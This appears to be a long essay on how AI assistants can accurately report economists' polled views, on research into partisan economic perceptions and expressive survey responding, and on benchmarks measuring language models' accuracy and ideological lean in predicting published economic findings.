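In a May 2026 poll, by contrast, about two-thirds of the panel were uncertain whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years, while 9% agreed that it would and 25% disagreed, weighted by confidence (Clark Center, *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*). An assistant that reported this as "economists are divided" would suggest two camps, each sure of itself. The headline of Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) summarizes the result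 accurately. The same panel was less uncertain about whether AI would reduce the earning power of large numbers of highly skilled workers: 51% agreed, 13% disagreed and 36% were uncertain. An assistant could accurately report this as "about half of them think so, and most of the rest aren't sure", whereas "economists agree" would overstate the consensus.

### Whether the dissenters share a politics

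Gordon and Dahl also looked for political camps. They used several statistical methods to cluster people by their answers and found no sign of two or three large groups, only a few individuals who differed from everyone else. For questions where views about markets or inequality might matter, they then marked which answer fitted a free-market outlook. If the panel had contained conservatives and liberals, some members would have consistently chosen that answer and others would have consistently rejected it. Instead, the votes were consistent with every member having the same chance of giving each answer (p = 0.70).

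Van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed the panel with more questions, nearly 200, and came to a different conclusion. They argued that clustering is the wrong tool because people can differ by degree without forming groups, as they do in height. So they used principal component analysis, which finds the single line along which the economists' answers spread out most.

The researchers found a line along which economists' answers differed, and it was recognisably political. Economists at one end favoured school vouchers and doubted the value of public infrastructure spending. Those at the other end supported the Obama administration's stimulus and its rescue of the car makers, and thought that Amazon was using its market power to restrict the supply of books. Positions on the line explained only 10–12% of the variation in answers, but none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the votes produced a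 figure that high. For the 31 economists who answered both an earlier and a later set of questions, positions on the two sets had a correlation of 0.85.

Economists' positions also correlated with their affiliations. Those who had worked for Republican administrations or right-leaning think tanks were further towards the free-market end. So were professors at Chicago, Stanford and Yale, which the researchers classed as "freshwater" departments, compared with those at the "saltwater" departments of Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Where economists earned their doctorates made no clear difference, so departments seem to hire like-minded people more than they change people's views. The sample was small, with 47 economists, only five of whom had right-wing affiliations.

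The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Most of the panel is in the middle and most answers have little to do with politics, but a modest lean shows up on politically charged questions. Several of those questions concern whether a policy was worthwhile rather than what it did. An overwhelming majority agreed that the Obama stimulus had reduced unemployment, but there was more disagreement and uncertainty about whether its benefits would exceed its costs. The second question is one of those most closely tied to the political line.

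But economists also divide along this line on some purely causal questions. One of the statements most closely tied to it was that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. So an assistant can't assume that economists' answers to causal questions are free of their politics.

The votes are public, so anyone can check whether a particular poll split along political lines. In the housing poll, 12 of the 16 voters from saltwater departments rejected the claim that a freeze would substantially improve availability, and none accepted it. Of the 22 voters from freshwater departments, 18 rejected it and two accepted it. Fifteen of the 16 saltwater economists agreed that a freeze would substantially deter investment, compared with 15 of the 22 freshwater economists, which is the reverse of what one would expect if politics drove the answers. A department is a crude proxy for a person's politics,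 and the numbers are small. Even so, these results would help a user who suspects that only free-market economists oppose rent freezes.

### From opinions to findings

Economists' votes on the panel are opinions, so an assistant could try relying on their research instead. That helps only if the research is less political than the opinions. Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu tested this by training a program to predict economists' political behaviour from the phrases in their academic articles. The program could predict that behaviour, and its predictions also matched how economists had voted on some of the panel's political questions. Where several economists had estimated the same quantity, such as how strongly top earners respond to tax rates, their estimates tended to suit their predicted politics.

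The correlation between economists' politics and their findings could have arisen in two ways. Left-leaning economists may choose methods that produce left-leaning results, or economists who keep finding that taxes do little harm may move to the left, which would suggest they are open-minded. Van Gunten and colleagues found that members of the panel who shared co-authors tended to have similar politics. An assistant that counts papers should therefore treat five studies by one circle of colleagues as weaker evidence than five by economists with no ties to each other.

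Experiments avoid the problem of whether economists' politics or their findings came first. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, and randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one or no one. The economists agreed less with the same statement when the name was less mainstream or missing. Respect for expertise could explain part of this, since a well-known name is some evidence that a claim is sound. But it doesn't easily explain why the size of the effect also varied with the economists' own politics.

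Researchers in other fields behave similarly when they review each other's work. In an experiment that Borjas and Breznau describe in the study below, Norwegian researchers evaluated a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Everyone saw the same design, but those who read a version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the design higher.

None of these experiments shows that researchers' politics change their estimates. Testing that would require giving researchers with different politics the same data and question, then comparing their results.

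### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke had run nearly the same experiment for another purpose. They gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Together, the teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. No two teams got the same set of results, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

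Breznau and his co-authors concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and disagreed. The earlier analysis had tested for an effect of the teams' politics while holding their methods constant. If politics affects findings by influencing which methods a team picks, holding methods constant removes that effect.

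Borjas and Breznau found that, when methods were not held constant, pro-immigration teams tended to report that immigration increased support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams that it reduced support. After they adjusted for the teams' disciplines, size and experience, the gap between the two groups was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates. Combinations of five research choices accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. The choices included which countries to study and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number arriving each year. Either option is defensible, so a reviewer reading a single paper would see nothing wrong.

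The teams also graded each other's methods without knowing who had written them or what results they gave. The moderate teams' methods scored highest, at 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for the anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for the pro-immigration ones. Strong views may lead to worse research, or reviewers may just like conventional methods. All the teams had started by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect, and those who stayed close to it would have looked conventional.

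One weakness of the main result is that it depends heavily on adjustments to the raw estimates. Before any adjustment, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. The adjustments increase the gap to 0.085, and nearly all of the increase comes from comparing teams within the same academic discipline. Another weakness is that only nine teams were anti-immigration.

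In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but disputed the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau had sorted the teams into categories by discipline, which left four teams each alone in a category. A team that is alone has no influence on a comparison within categories, so those four teams and their 80 estimates effectively dropped out. All four contradicted the claim about politics. Auspurg and Brüderl call the single-team categories a coding error and report that the effect is no longer statistically significant once they correct it. The effect also disappears when they measure the results and weight the models as Breznau had done in the earlier paper.

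They then estimated 84 versions of the analysis with different controls, categories and weights. According to the Substack post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes the critique at length, the link between politics and results was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them. The other three were the version Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants of it.

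In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error simply false and say that the critique contains no new evidence that would require them to correct their conclusions. Their original paper included its own large check, which found a significant effect of politics in 88% of 883 versions, though by a looser standard. Both sides used the same 71 teams, yet Borjas and Breznau's checks nearly always find the effect and their critics' almost never do. Each side chose which versions were reasonable, and counting versions can't show which side chose better.

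The critics have the stronger case, whether or not "error" is the right word, because a result that depends on leaving out four of the 71 teams is too fragile to rely on. But finding no significant effect of politics doesn't prove there is none. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to show up.

A reader commenting under the Substack post raises a different doubt, that it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, whereas many academics on the left hope for the opposite. If the researchers didn't know which result suited their side, the experiment was a poor test for bias. The participants were also mostly sociologists and political scientists, so the experiment provides little evidence about economists in particular.

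Nobody disputes that the estimates varied widely. An assistant that had read only one of the 71 analyses could have told a user in good faith that immigration increases support for social programmes, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on which analysis it had read. The two main studies of California's $20 minimum wage also reach different estimates, using similar job counts but different comparison states. On such questions, an assistant learns more by reading several teams' work than by guessing one team's politics.

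### When an assistant can say that economists agree

An assistant should say "economists agree" only about a claim that economists have voted on. Agreement that a rent freeze would deter investment doesn't imply agreement on how many apartments the city would lose, or on whether sitting tenants deserve the protection. A reasonable threshold would be at least three-quarters of all votes, including uncertain ones, on one side and no more than a tenth on the other. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but this one is stricter than the two-thirds that Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez use because people tend to take "economists agree" to mean that nearly all of them do.

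All three statements in the housing poll would pass. The statement about AI and skilled workers' earnings would fail, with 51% in favour. On AI and unemployment, the assistant should say that most of the economists didn't know. It should say "economists disagree" only in cases such as fracking, where large numbers voted each way.

An assistant that says economists agree should also say which economists. The Clark Center panel consists of a few dozen professors, nearly all from a handful of elite American universities, and the American Economic Association's surveys depend on the roughly one-fifth of members who reply. If the two give different answers to the same question, the assistant has to report both. For a politically charged question such as the minimum wage, it should check how the votes divide between departments or, better, between economists who have worked for each party. If the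 majority comes almost entirely from one side, that is a reason not to say that economists agree.

Where there is no poll of economists, the assistant has to describe the studies and shouldn't present its own reading of them as the profession's view.

With a poll to cite, the answer about rent freezes could be as short as this:

In a poll of leading US economists, 33 of 41 thought a four-year rent freeze in New York would substantially deter private investment in housing. Two disagreed and six were unsure.

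Those votes are predictions. If the city freezes rents and developers keep building as fast as they do in comparable cities, that comparison should count for more than the poll, and the assistant should say so even if the economists haven't been polled again.

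## What partisans believe about the economy and whom they credit or blame

Most people who ask an assistant about the economy already have a view of it, and in the United States that view depends heavily on whether their party holds the presidency. In September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 41% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans rated the economy as excellent or good. By April 2025, less than three months into Donald Trump's second term, 11% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans did. The figure for all Americans hardly changed, because the fall among Democrats roughly offset the rise among Republicans. These ratings are from Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), which counts people who lean towards a party with that party.

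| Economy "excellent" or "good" | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| April 2020 | 37% | 11% | 23% |
| April 2021 | 36% | 39% | 37% |
| July 2022 | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| September 2024 | 10% | 41% | 25% |
| April 2025 | 36% | 11% | 23% |
| January 2026 | 49% | 10% | 28% |
| July 2026 | 41% | 10% | 24% |

Events also affect how partisans rate the economy. When the pandemic hit in early 2020, ratings collapsed in both parties. Between January and July 2026, the share of Republicans with a good opinion of the economy fell by 8 points, although their own party was in power. Over the same months, the share of Americans who were very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% to 56%.

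Some of the change in partisans' views of the economy after an election happens before the new president takes office. AP-NORC's *Negativity about the national economy persists* (2024) reports that 61% of Democrats called the economy good in October 2024 and 51% did in December, when Biden was still in office. That December, 16% of Republicans were positive about the economy, but 69% expected it to improve in 2025.

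The University of Michigan's consumer survey shows the same reversal. Its researchers build an index of sentiment from five questions about household finances, business conditions and whether it's a good time to make big purchases. *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* (Sahm, 2026) reports that Republicans averaged 55 points higher on the index than Democrats over three months of 2026. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of households by income was only 13 points. The party gap was less than 20 points in the spring of 2008.

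Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has dismissed the Michigan index as "just a political survey". Sahm, a former Federal Reserve forecaster, replies that sentiment fell in both parties when petrol prices rose in 2026 and during the inflation of 2021 and 2022. But she accepts that politics now distorts the headline number. When Michigan moved its survey from the phone to the web in 2024, the share of Republican respondents fell and the share of Democrats rose. With a gap of 55 points between the parties, replacing ten Republicans in every hundred respondents with Democrats lowers the index by 5.5 points. Sahm calculates that with the party shares of early 2024, the index would have been 7 points higher and would not have reached a record low. An assistant asked why Americans have never been gloomier should therefore mention that the survey's mix of respondents has changed.

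Party matters much less when people describe their own lives. Using daily Gallup data, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that people were most likely to give political answers to questions about society, and less likely to do so when asked about their personal finances. Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, likewise found that partisanship affects people's expectations for the national economy but not for their own finances.

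### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

Suppose a Republican tells a pollster in 2024 that unemployment is rising, even though his friends have all found work easily. This may be expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer that is more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. Researchers have two main explanations for it. One is cheerleading, in which he knows or suspects that unemployment isn't rising but says it is to register disapproval of Biden. The other is biased inference, in which he has no figure in mind and infers an answer from his certainty that Biden is doing a bad job, without stopping to think about his friends. He then believes his answer when he gives it, and he would probably reason the same way when deciding how to vote.

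Political scientists had long treated partisans' survey answers about the economy as real beliefs. In 1988, a survey asked Americans whether unemployment had gone up or down since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan. More than 80% of strong Republicans answered correctly, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether paying people for correct answers would change their responses. In 2004 and 2008 they asked representative samples of Americans for facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They counted an error as congenial if it made the respondent's party look better and uncongenial if it made the party look worse. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial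 errors, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

Asking people to be accurate reduced bias about as much as paying them did. In 2008 Prior and colleagues showed another group a message saying that these questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to be accurate. The bias in that group was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 points among people who were offered payment and 9.9 points among people who got neither. When the questions mentioned President Bush by name, the message and the payment were only about half as effective, although that difference could be due to chance.

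Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, got larger effects. Payment shrank the gaps between Democrats and Republicans by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. They also worked out mathematically why payment might fail to remove a gap even if nobody sincerely disagreed. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Let p be the probability the respondent gives to that answer being right, c the pleasure of cheering for the party, and I the reward for being correct, with c and I both measured against the satisfaction of answering honestly. The respondent gives the partisan answer whenever

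c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

A Democrat who thinks the pro-Democratic answer has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3) will give it without payment if c is at least 0.4. A reward of I = 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so fewer people cheer. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the threshold is zero at any reward, because cheering doesn't lower her chance of being right.

Bullock and colleagues offered some people money both for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The gaps between partisans' answers were then about 80% smaller than without payment, apparently because many partisans knew that they didn't know the answer. But the 80% figure probably overstates how much of the gap is insincere, because a sure payment for "don't know" also attracts people who honestly hold a partisan belief but aren't very confident in it.

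Later research suggests a smaller role for expressive responding. In pooled data from 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents, the average gap between the parties was about 19% of the answer scale. It fell to about 14% when researchers discouraged partisan answers, for example by paying for accuracy or appealing for honesty. Payment alone removed about a third of the bias. The effect may be larger for the economy, one of the topics with the strongest evidence of expressive responding. The true share of insincere answers could also be higher because some of the methods used to discourage them are weak.

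Some partisans certainly cheerlead, giving answers they know are wrong to support their side. When researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asked which was bigger, about 15% of Republicans chose Trump's visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. It is hard to see how anyone could do that by mistake. But on most questions, the results fit either cheerleading or mistaken inference. Both explanations also imply that the most committed partisans should favor their side most in their answers, and there is little sign of that in the pooled data.

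### Betting on figures nobody has seen

Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to look them up. Matthew Graham of Temple University avoided this problem by asking about statistics that the government had not yet published. In his experiment, more than 2,800 Americans predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation in April and May 2025 (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Some, chosen at random, would receive $2 for a correct prediction.

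Without the reward, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. With it, the gap was 0.38, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. The reward did seem to make people try harder, as they spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page. Graham also had people write down their thoughts before predicting, and their reasoning was much the same whether or not they could win money. He concluded that the gap that opened after Trump took office was mostly genuine, though he doesn't rule out a small expressive effect.

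Another experiment from the same period suggests the opposite. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans in September 2024, and a partly new group in March 2025, to forecast inflation for the coming year. Some would receive a fixed second payment of $4 a year later, and the rest would receive up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecasts had been.

Among people paid a fixed amount, Democrats' average inflation forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after the change of president. Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, a forecast of falling prices. When people were paid for accuracy, the gap was about 70% smaller, and the parties' averages no longer differed significantly.

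It's unclear which experiment is the better guide. The larger reward may explain part of the difference in results, though it was paid a year later and other research has not clearly shown that bigger rewards work better. The difference in questions probably matters more. People who don't know what a normal inflation rate is can easily type 15% or −5%, either to make a point or without thinking, and a reward discourages both. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect carelessness rather than cheerleading. Graham's measure combined three statistics, and he found that predictions of growth reflected people's general view of the economy better than predictions of inflation did. A reasonable reading is that people exaggerate specific numbers but mostly mean it when they say the economy is doing well or badly.

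It matters to an assistant whether partisans believe their wrong survey answers about the economy or give them only to cheer for their party. Evidence can correct a sincere belief, but someone who is only cheering already knows the right number or knows that they don't know it. Some political scientists argue that the distinction makes little difference, because the loyalty that leads people to cheer in a survey also guides their vote.

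### The same news, and opposite blame

Partisans who agree completely about the economic figures can still disagree about whom to credit or blame for them. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard) reports four experiments in the United States and Denmark in which participants read either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters and opponents of the government changed their view of the economy in the same way, but then engaged in selective attribution, crediting their own party for good news and blaming someone else for bad news.

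Bisgaard also gave people credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible, but the arguments made little difference. How persuasive people found them depended on whether the news they had read described a good or bad economy. In a recession, for example, a president's supporters welcome the argument that presidents have little control over growth, but they don't in a boom. When he asked open questions that didn't mention the government, people came up with arguments that suited their party on their own.

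The usual explanation for this pattern is motivated reasoning, meaning that people reach the conclusion that protects their side. The pattern can also arise without any wish to protect a party, if people have different beliefs about how competent the president is. Suppose the economy grows by 3%. A supporter who thinks the president's policies add a percentage point to growth will conclude that it would have been 2% without them, while an opponent who thinks they subtract a point will conclude 4%. If growth is zero instead, the supporter will believe that the president prevented a small recession, and the opponent that the president caused the stagnation. Both accept the official figure and apply the same belief to good and bad news, but they disagree about what growth would have been without the president's policies.

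Three American experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic tested the two explanations against each other. In the second, a week before the 2020 election, about 2,500 Democrats and Republicans read either encouraging or discouraging facts about cases, deaths, testing and treatments. Compared with the discouraging facts, the encouraging ones raised both parties' ratings of how the country was doing by about the same amount, roughly 17% of the scale. They also led Republicans to hold Trump more responsible, by 10% of the scale, and Democrats to hold him less responsible, by 6%. In the third experiment, a year into Biden's presidency, the encouraging facts led Democrats to hold Biden more responsible and Republicans to hold him less responsible.

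Beforehand, the researchers had asked participants how competent they thought the president was and how strongly they identified with a party. Beliefs about competence predicted who would assign responsibility selectively, and party identity added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. In the third experiment, they asked half the participants to be even-handed and warned them they would have to justify their answers, but these participants assigned responsibility just as selectively as the others. In Prior and colleagues' study, an appeal for accuracy had removed about two-thirds of the bias in answers about economic facts, so bias seems harder to reduce when people assign responsibility than when they answer factual questions.

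This favours the competence explanation without proving it. The researchers could randomise the news but not what people thought of the president, and in 2020 beliefs about Trump's competence were closely correlated with party identity (0.75). People may also have formed those beliefs through motivated reasoning years earlier. The evidence also comes from a pandemic rather than a recession, although there is a hint of the same pattern in economic data from 1998. Two-thirds of Republicans then approved of how Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was handling the economy, and those who thought it was doing well tended, if anything, to hold him more responsible, whereas protecting their own party would have meant holding him less responsible.

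Partisans sometimes blame their own president's policies. Pew Research Center asked Americans several times whether Trump's economic policies had made conditions better or worse. Between January and July 2026, the share of Republicans who answered "better" fell from 57% to 42%, and the share who answered "worse" rose from 18% to 28%. The share who said his policies hadn't had much effect rose by only 4 points, although most of the change should have gone to that answer if they had all been looking for excuses. Democrats' answers had less room to change, since 85% had already answered "worse" in January, and 89% did in July.

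### Two users and one study

People can take the same evidence into account and still disagree. Suppose two users ask an assistant whether a policy did harm. The first thinks there is a 70% chance that it did, and the second 20%. The assistant describes a study whose result is twice as likely if the policy did harm as if it didn't. If both users update correctly on that result, the first moves to about 82% and the second to about 33%.

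By Bayes' rule, each user should double the odds they started with. The first user's odds rise from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 82%, and the second user's rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. Both have updated correctly, but the first is now fairly sure that the policy did harm while the second still thinks it probably didn't, and the gap between them has shrunk only from 50 percentage points to 49.

More studies of the same strength would bring them together, slowly at first.

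| Studies | First user | Second user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 1 | 82% | 33% | 49 points |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 3 | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 10 points |

The table assumes the studies are independent. Many contested causal questions have only a few good studies, and their results don't all agree, so two reasonable people could hold very different views for years.

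A biased user, by contrast, might double his odds when a study finds harm but leave them unchanged when an equally good study finds none. An assistant can't detect this bias from his reaction to one study or from the fact that he still disagrees. Even a user who updates correctly may have started from a wrong estimate. The second user's 20% could come from careful reading or from years of one-sided news.

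The assistant should give both users its own estimate and explain how strong the study is. Both can use a statement like "We'd be about twice as likely to see this result if the policy did harm than if it didn't." The assistant shouldn't tell the first user that harm is 82% likely and the second that it is 33% likely, even though the arithmetic is right both times.

### Whether experts change minds

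How much a study should change someone's mind also depends on how much they trust the person describing it. In the example, suppose an honest source would report evidence of harm 80% of the time if the policy did harm and 40% of the time if it didn't, which gives the factor of two. Now suppose the second user thinks there is a one-half probability that the source would report harm whatever the truth. She would then expect a report of harm 90% of the time if the policy did harm and 70% of the time if it didn't. The factor drops to about 1.3, and her estimate of the probability that the policy did harm rises only from 20% to 24%.

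She may be wrong about the source, but given her suspicion she is right to change her view so little. This could be why GPT-4.1, in the experiment described earlier, had more trouble persuading people of economists' views when those people thought it was politically biased. Repeating that economists agree wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that economists, or the assistant quoting them, would say the same thing regardless.

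In an experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch, all participants made a forecast, saw the inflation projections of the Federal Reserve's policymakers, and then forecast again. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats appeared to learn more from the projections than Republicans did. Paying for accuracy removed most of this difference by making Democrats move less towards the Fed, rather than by making Republicans move more. Some of the Democrats' apparent respect for the Fed may therefore have been expressive too. Experiments that tell people what experts think and then ask for their opinion, without paying for accuracy, could overstate how much the experts convinced them.

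The remaining differences were mainly between people whose party held the presidency and people whose party didn't, and among those who were pessimistic about the economy. Kuang and colleagues, cited by Rholes and Wabitsch, found that people who saw the Fed as politically aligned with the president gave more weight to what it told them. An election may therefore change the public's reasons for listening to the Fed's economists, even when the economists stay the same. Around Trump's second inauguration, Binder, Couture and Smit found that Republicans expected much lower inflation than Democrats did. Tariffs and Trump stood out in the answers to their open question about what would affect inflation.

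An expert's forecast is also fairly easy to accept, because few people have a strong attachment to any particular view of next year's inflation rate. Explanations of what caused an outcome are closer to questions of blame, on which Bisgaard's arguments had little effect. People can also learn what economists think without agreeing with it.

Hirs-Garzón, Hwang and Jo (2026), in *How Partisanship Shapes Economics Expectations*, have registered a trial. They plan to tell some Americans what studies have found about the economic effects of tariffs, show others media coverage of the policy debate, and give a control group nothing. They will then measure beliefs about the economy and approval of the government. If the findings change people's beliefs about the economy but not their approval of the government, people will have accepted the economics and kept their view of who deserves credit or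 blame, as they did in Bisgaard's experiments.

### Answering a partisan question

The evidence gives an assistant no good reason to assume that someone who asks how the president ruined the economy is only venting. Some people exaggerate in surveys, but in Graham's experiment most of the partisan gap remained when money was at stake. People who choose to ask a question are also more likely to want the answer than people responding to a poll. Taking someone seriously who is only venting wastes a few sentences, but treating a sincere question as a provocation insults the person who asked and probably confirms any suspicion that the assistant is biased.

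The assistant should settle the figures first, separately from the question of who is responsible. Leaving out the president's name may help, since mentioning Bush seems to have made Prior and colleagues' respondents more partisan. The assistant shouldn't expect the figures to change whom the user blames. A user who accepts a correction and then finds another reason to blame the same person may be rationalising, or may have a belief about the president's competence that the correction didn't address. Repeating the statistic won't help in either case. The assistant can instead offer evidence about what would have happened otherwise, since that is what the two sides disagree about.

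The 1988 survey question shows how this would work. To someone who asks whether Reagan brought unemployment down, an assistant could begin:

Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988. Reagan was president for most of that period, but to know how much of the drop he caused, we'd need to estimate what unemployment would have been under different policies.

The assistant would then give the best estimates of that difference and say how far to trust them. A Democrat and a Republican could both accept all of this and still disagree about how much credit Reagan deserves. The assistant would have failed only if either of them came away believing that unemployment had risen.

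## How accurate and well calibrated models are on contested economic questions

To say how much of a fall in unemployment a president caused, an assistant must be able to judge economic evidence and know how often its judgements are wrong. Researchers have tested both abilities by asking models to predict what published studies found or to vote on the same statements as the Clark Center panel.

Early studies were less demanding tests of the models. Iazdi (2023), in *Vieses Orto-Heterodoxos e os Algoritmos Economistas do ChatGPT*, had academic economists in Brazil judge ChatGPT's policy recommendations and found no consistent lean towards orthodox (mainstream) or heterodox economics. The judges' own views seemed to affect their judgments, since economists who claimed to be more heterodox tended to see the policies as more heterodox. *Comparing advice on climate policy* set ChatGPT's answers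 beside a global survey of experts, and *Revealed Preferences* compared its opinions with those of the economics profession. Such comparisons can show whether a chatbot's opinions resemble those of economists, but not whether it is right about what a policy did.

### Predicting what published studies found

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of cause and effect. It contains 10,490 main findings, which language models extracted from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each entry names a cause and an outcome, describes the setting, and records whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no statistically significant effect or had mixed effects. The model being tested is given everything except the result. For example, it might be told that a state raised its minimum wage during a recession and asked how that affected employment.

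Three economics professors, two of them on the team, checked 206 entries and approved 83.5%. They approved 86.6% of the entries that passed an automatic filter. They mostly objected that a finding was not central to the paper or not properly causal, and rarely disputed its recorded direction.

On a sample of 1,807 findings, two Google models did best, getting 84% right in economics and 83% in finance. Closed models averaged 73% and open models about 60%.

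The models did far worse when a cause had no clear effect. Across the benchmark's tasks, they correctly identified 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but only 35% of mixed effects and 19% of cases with no significant effect. An assistant with this habit would tend to tell users that California's $20 minimum wage changed employment, although one serious answer is that it did not. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because a study that is too small can miss a real effect.

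Models also rarely answered that they did not know. When the researchers removed the description of the setting and let GPT-4o, an older model, answer "unknown", it did so less than 10% of the time.

In a second task, models also saw a related study from another setting. This helped when the two studies had the same result. When the results differed, accuracy fell from 56% without the related study to 44% with it, because models often copied its result. An assistant that searches the web and finds one good study of another state could easily make the same mistake.

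Three economists each tried ten questions from every task, with the same information as the models. They correctly predicted 36% of the economics results and 70% of the finance results, compared with 56% and 92% for closed models on the same questions. When both groups also had a related study, the economists got 70% right and the closed models 69%. When that study had a different result, the economists got 47% right and the closed models 36%.

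With so few questions, a few different answers could change these rankings. The models may also have memorized some of the papers. In a separate check, closed models could name the source paper's title, an author and the journal in 23% of cases on average, but models that could name the paper weren't reliably more likely to predict its result correctly.

### Which way the errors lean

Most of the same researchers then used the benchmark to study ideology in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. Lee and colleagues tested 20 models on the 1,056 contested findings described earlier, on which market-oriented and interventionist outlooks disagree. All 20 were less accurate on these than on the rest. Closed models averaged 61% on contested findings and 75% on the others, while open models averaged 52% and 64%.

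For 878 of the contested findings, the published result matched what one of the two outlooks predicted. It matched the interventionist outlook in 507 cases (57.7%) and the market outlook in 371. The researchers used these cases to calculate two measures of lean, an accuracy gap and a directional error score.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions where the published result favours intervention and gets 80 right, then answers 100 where the result favours markets and gets 65 right. Its accuracy gap is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. The directional error score uses only the 55 wrong answers. If 21 of those favour intervention, 10 favour markets and 24 favour neither, the score is 100 × (21 − 10) ÷ 55 = 20. A positive score means that more of the wrong answers favour intervention than markets.

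The accuracy gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. The table shows nine of the closed models and both averages.

| Model | Right when result suits intervention | Right when result suits markets | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
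| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

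The neutral point for the directional scores is about −8 rather than zero, because a model can wrongly give the interventionist answer only when the published result favors markets, and there are fewer of those cases. The −8 is the score of a model that is wrong equally often on both kinds of case and gives the opposing outlook's answer in half its errors. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore close to neutral, and the closed models' average of +2.3 is a stronger lean toward interventionist answers than its distance from zero suggests.

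Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are the only models without a positive gap. With this number of questions, a gap of up to about 6 points in either direction could be due to chance, so none of the three clearly favours the market side. Newer models generally have smaller gaps. Google's and xAI's gaps nearly disappeared between one generation and the next, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 both had gaps of about 10 points.

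The gap also varied by subject. It was 20.2 points for health care and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade, which had just 38 findings.

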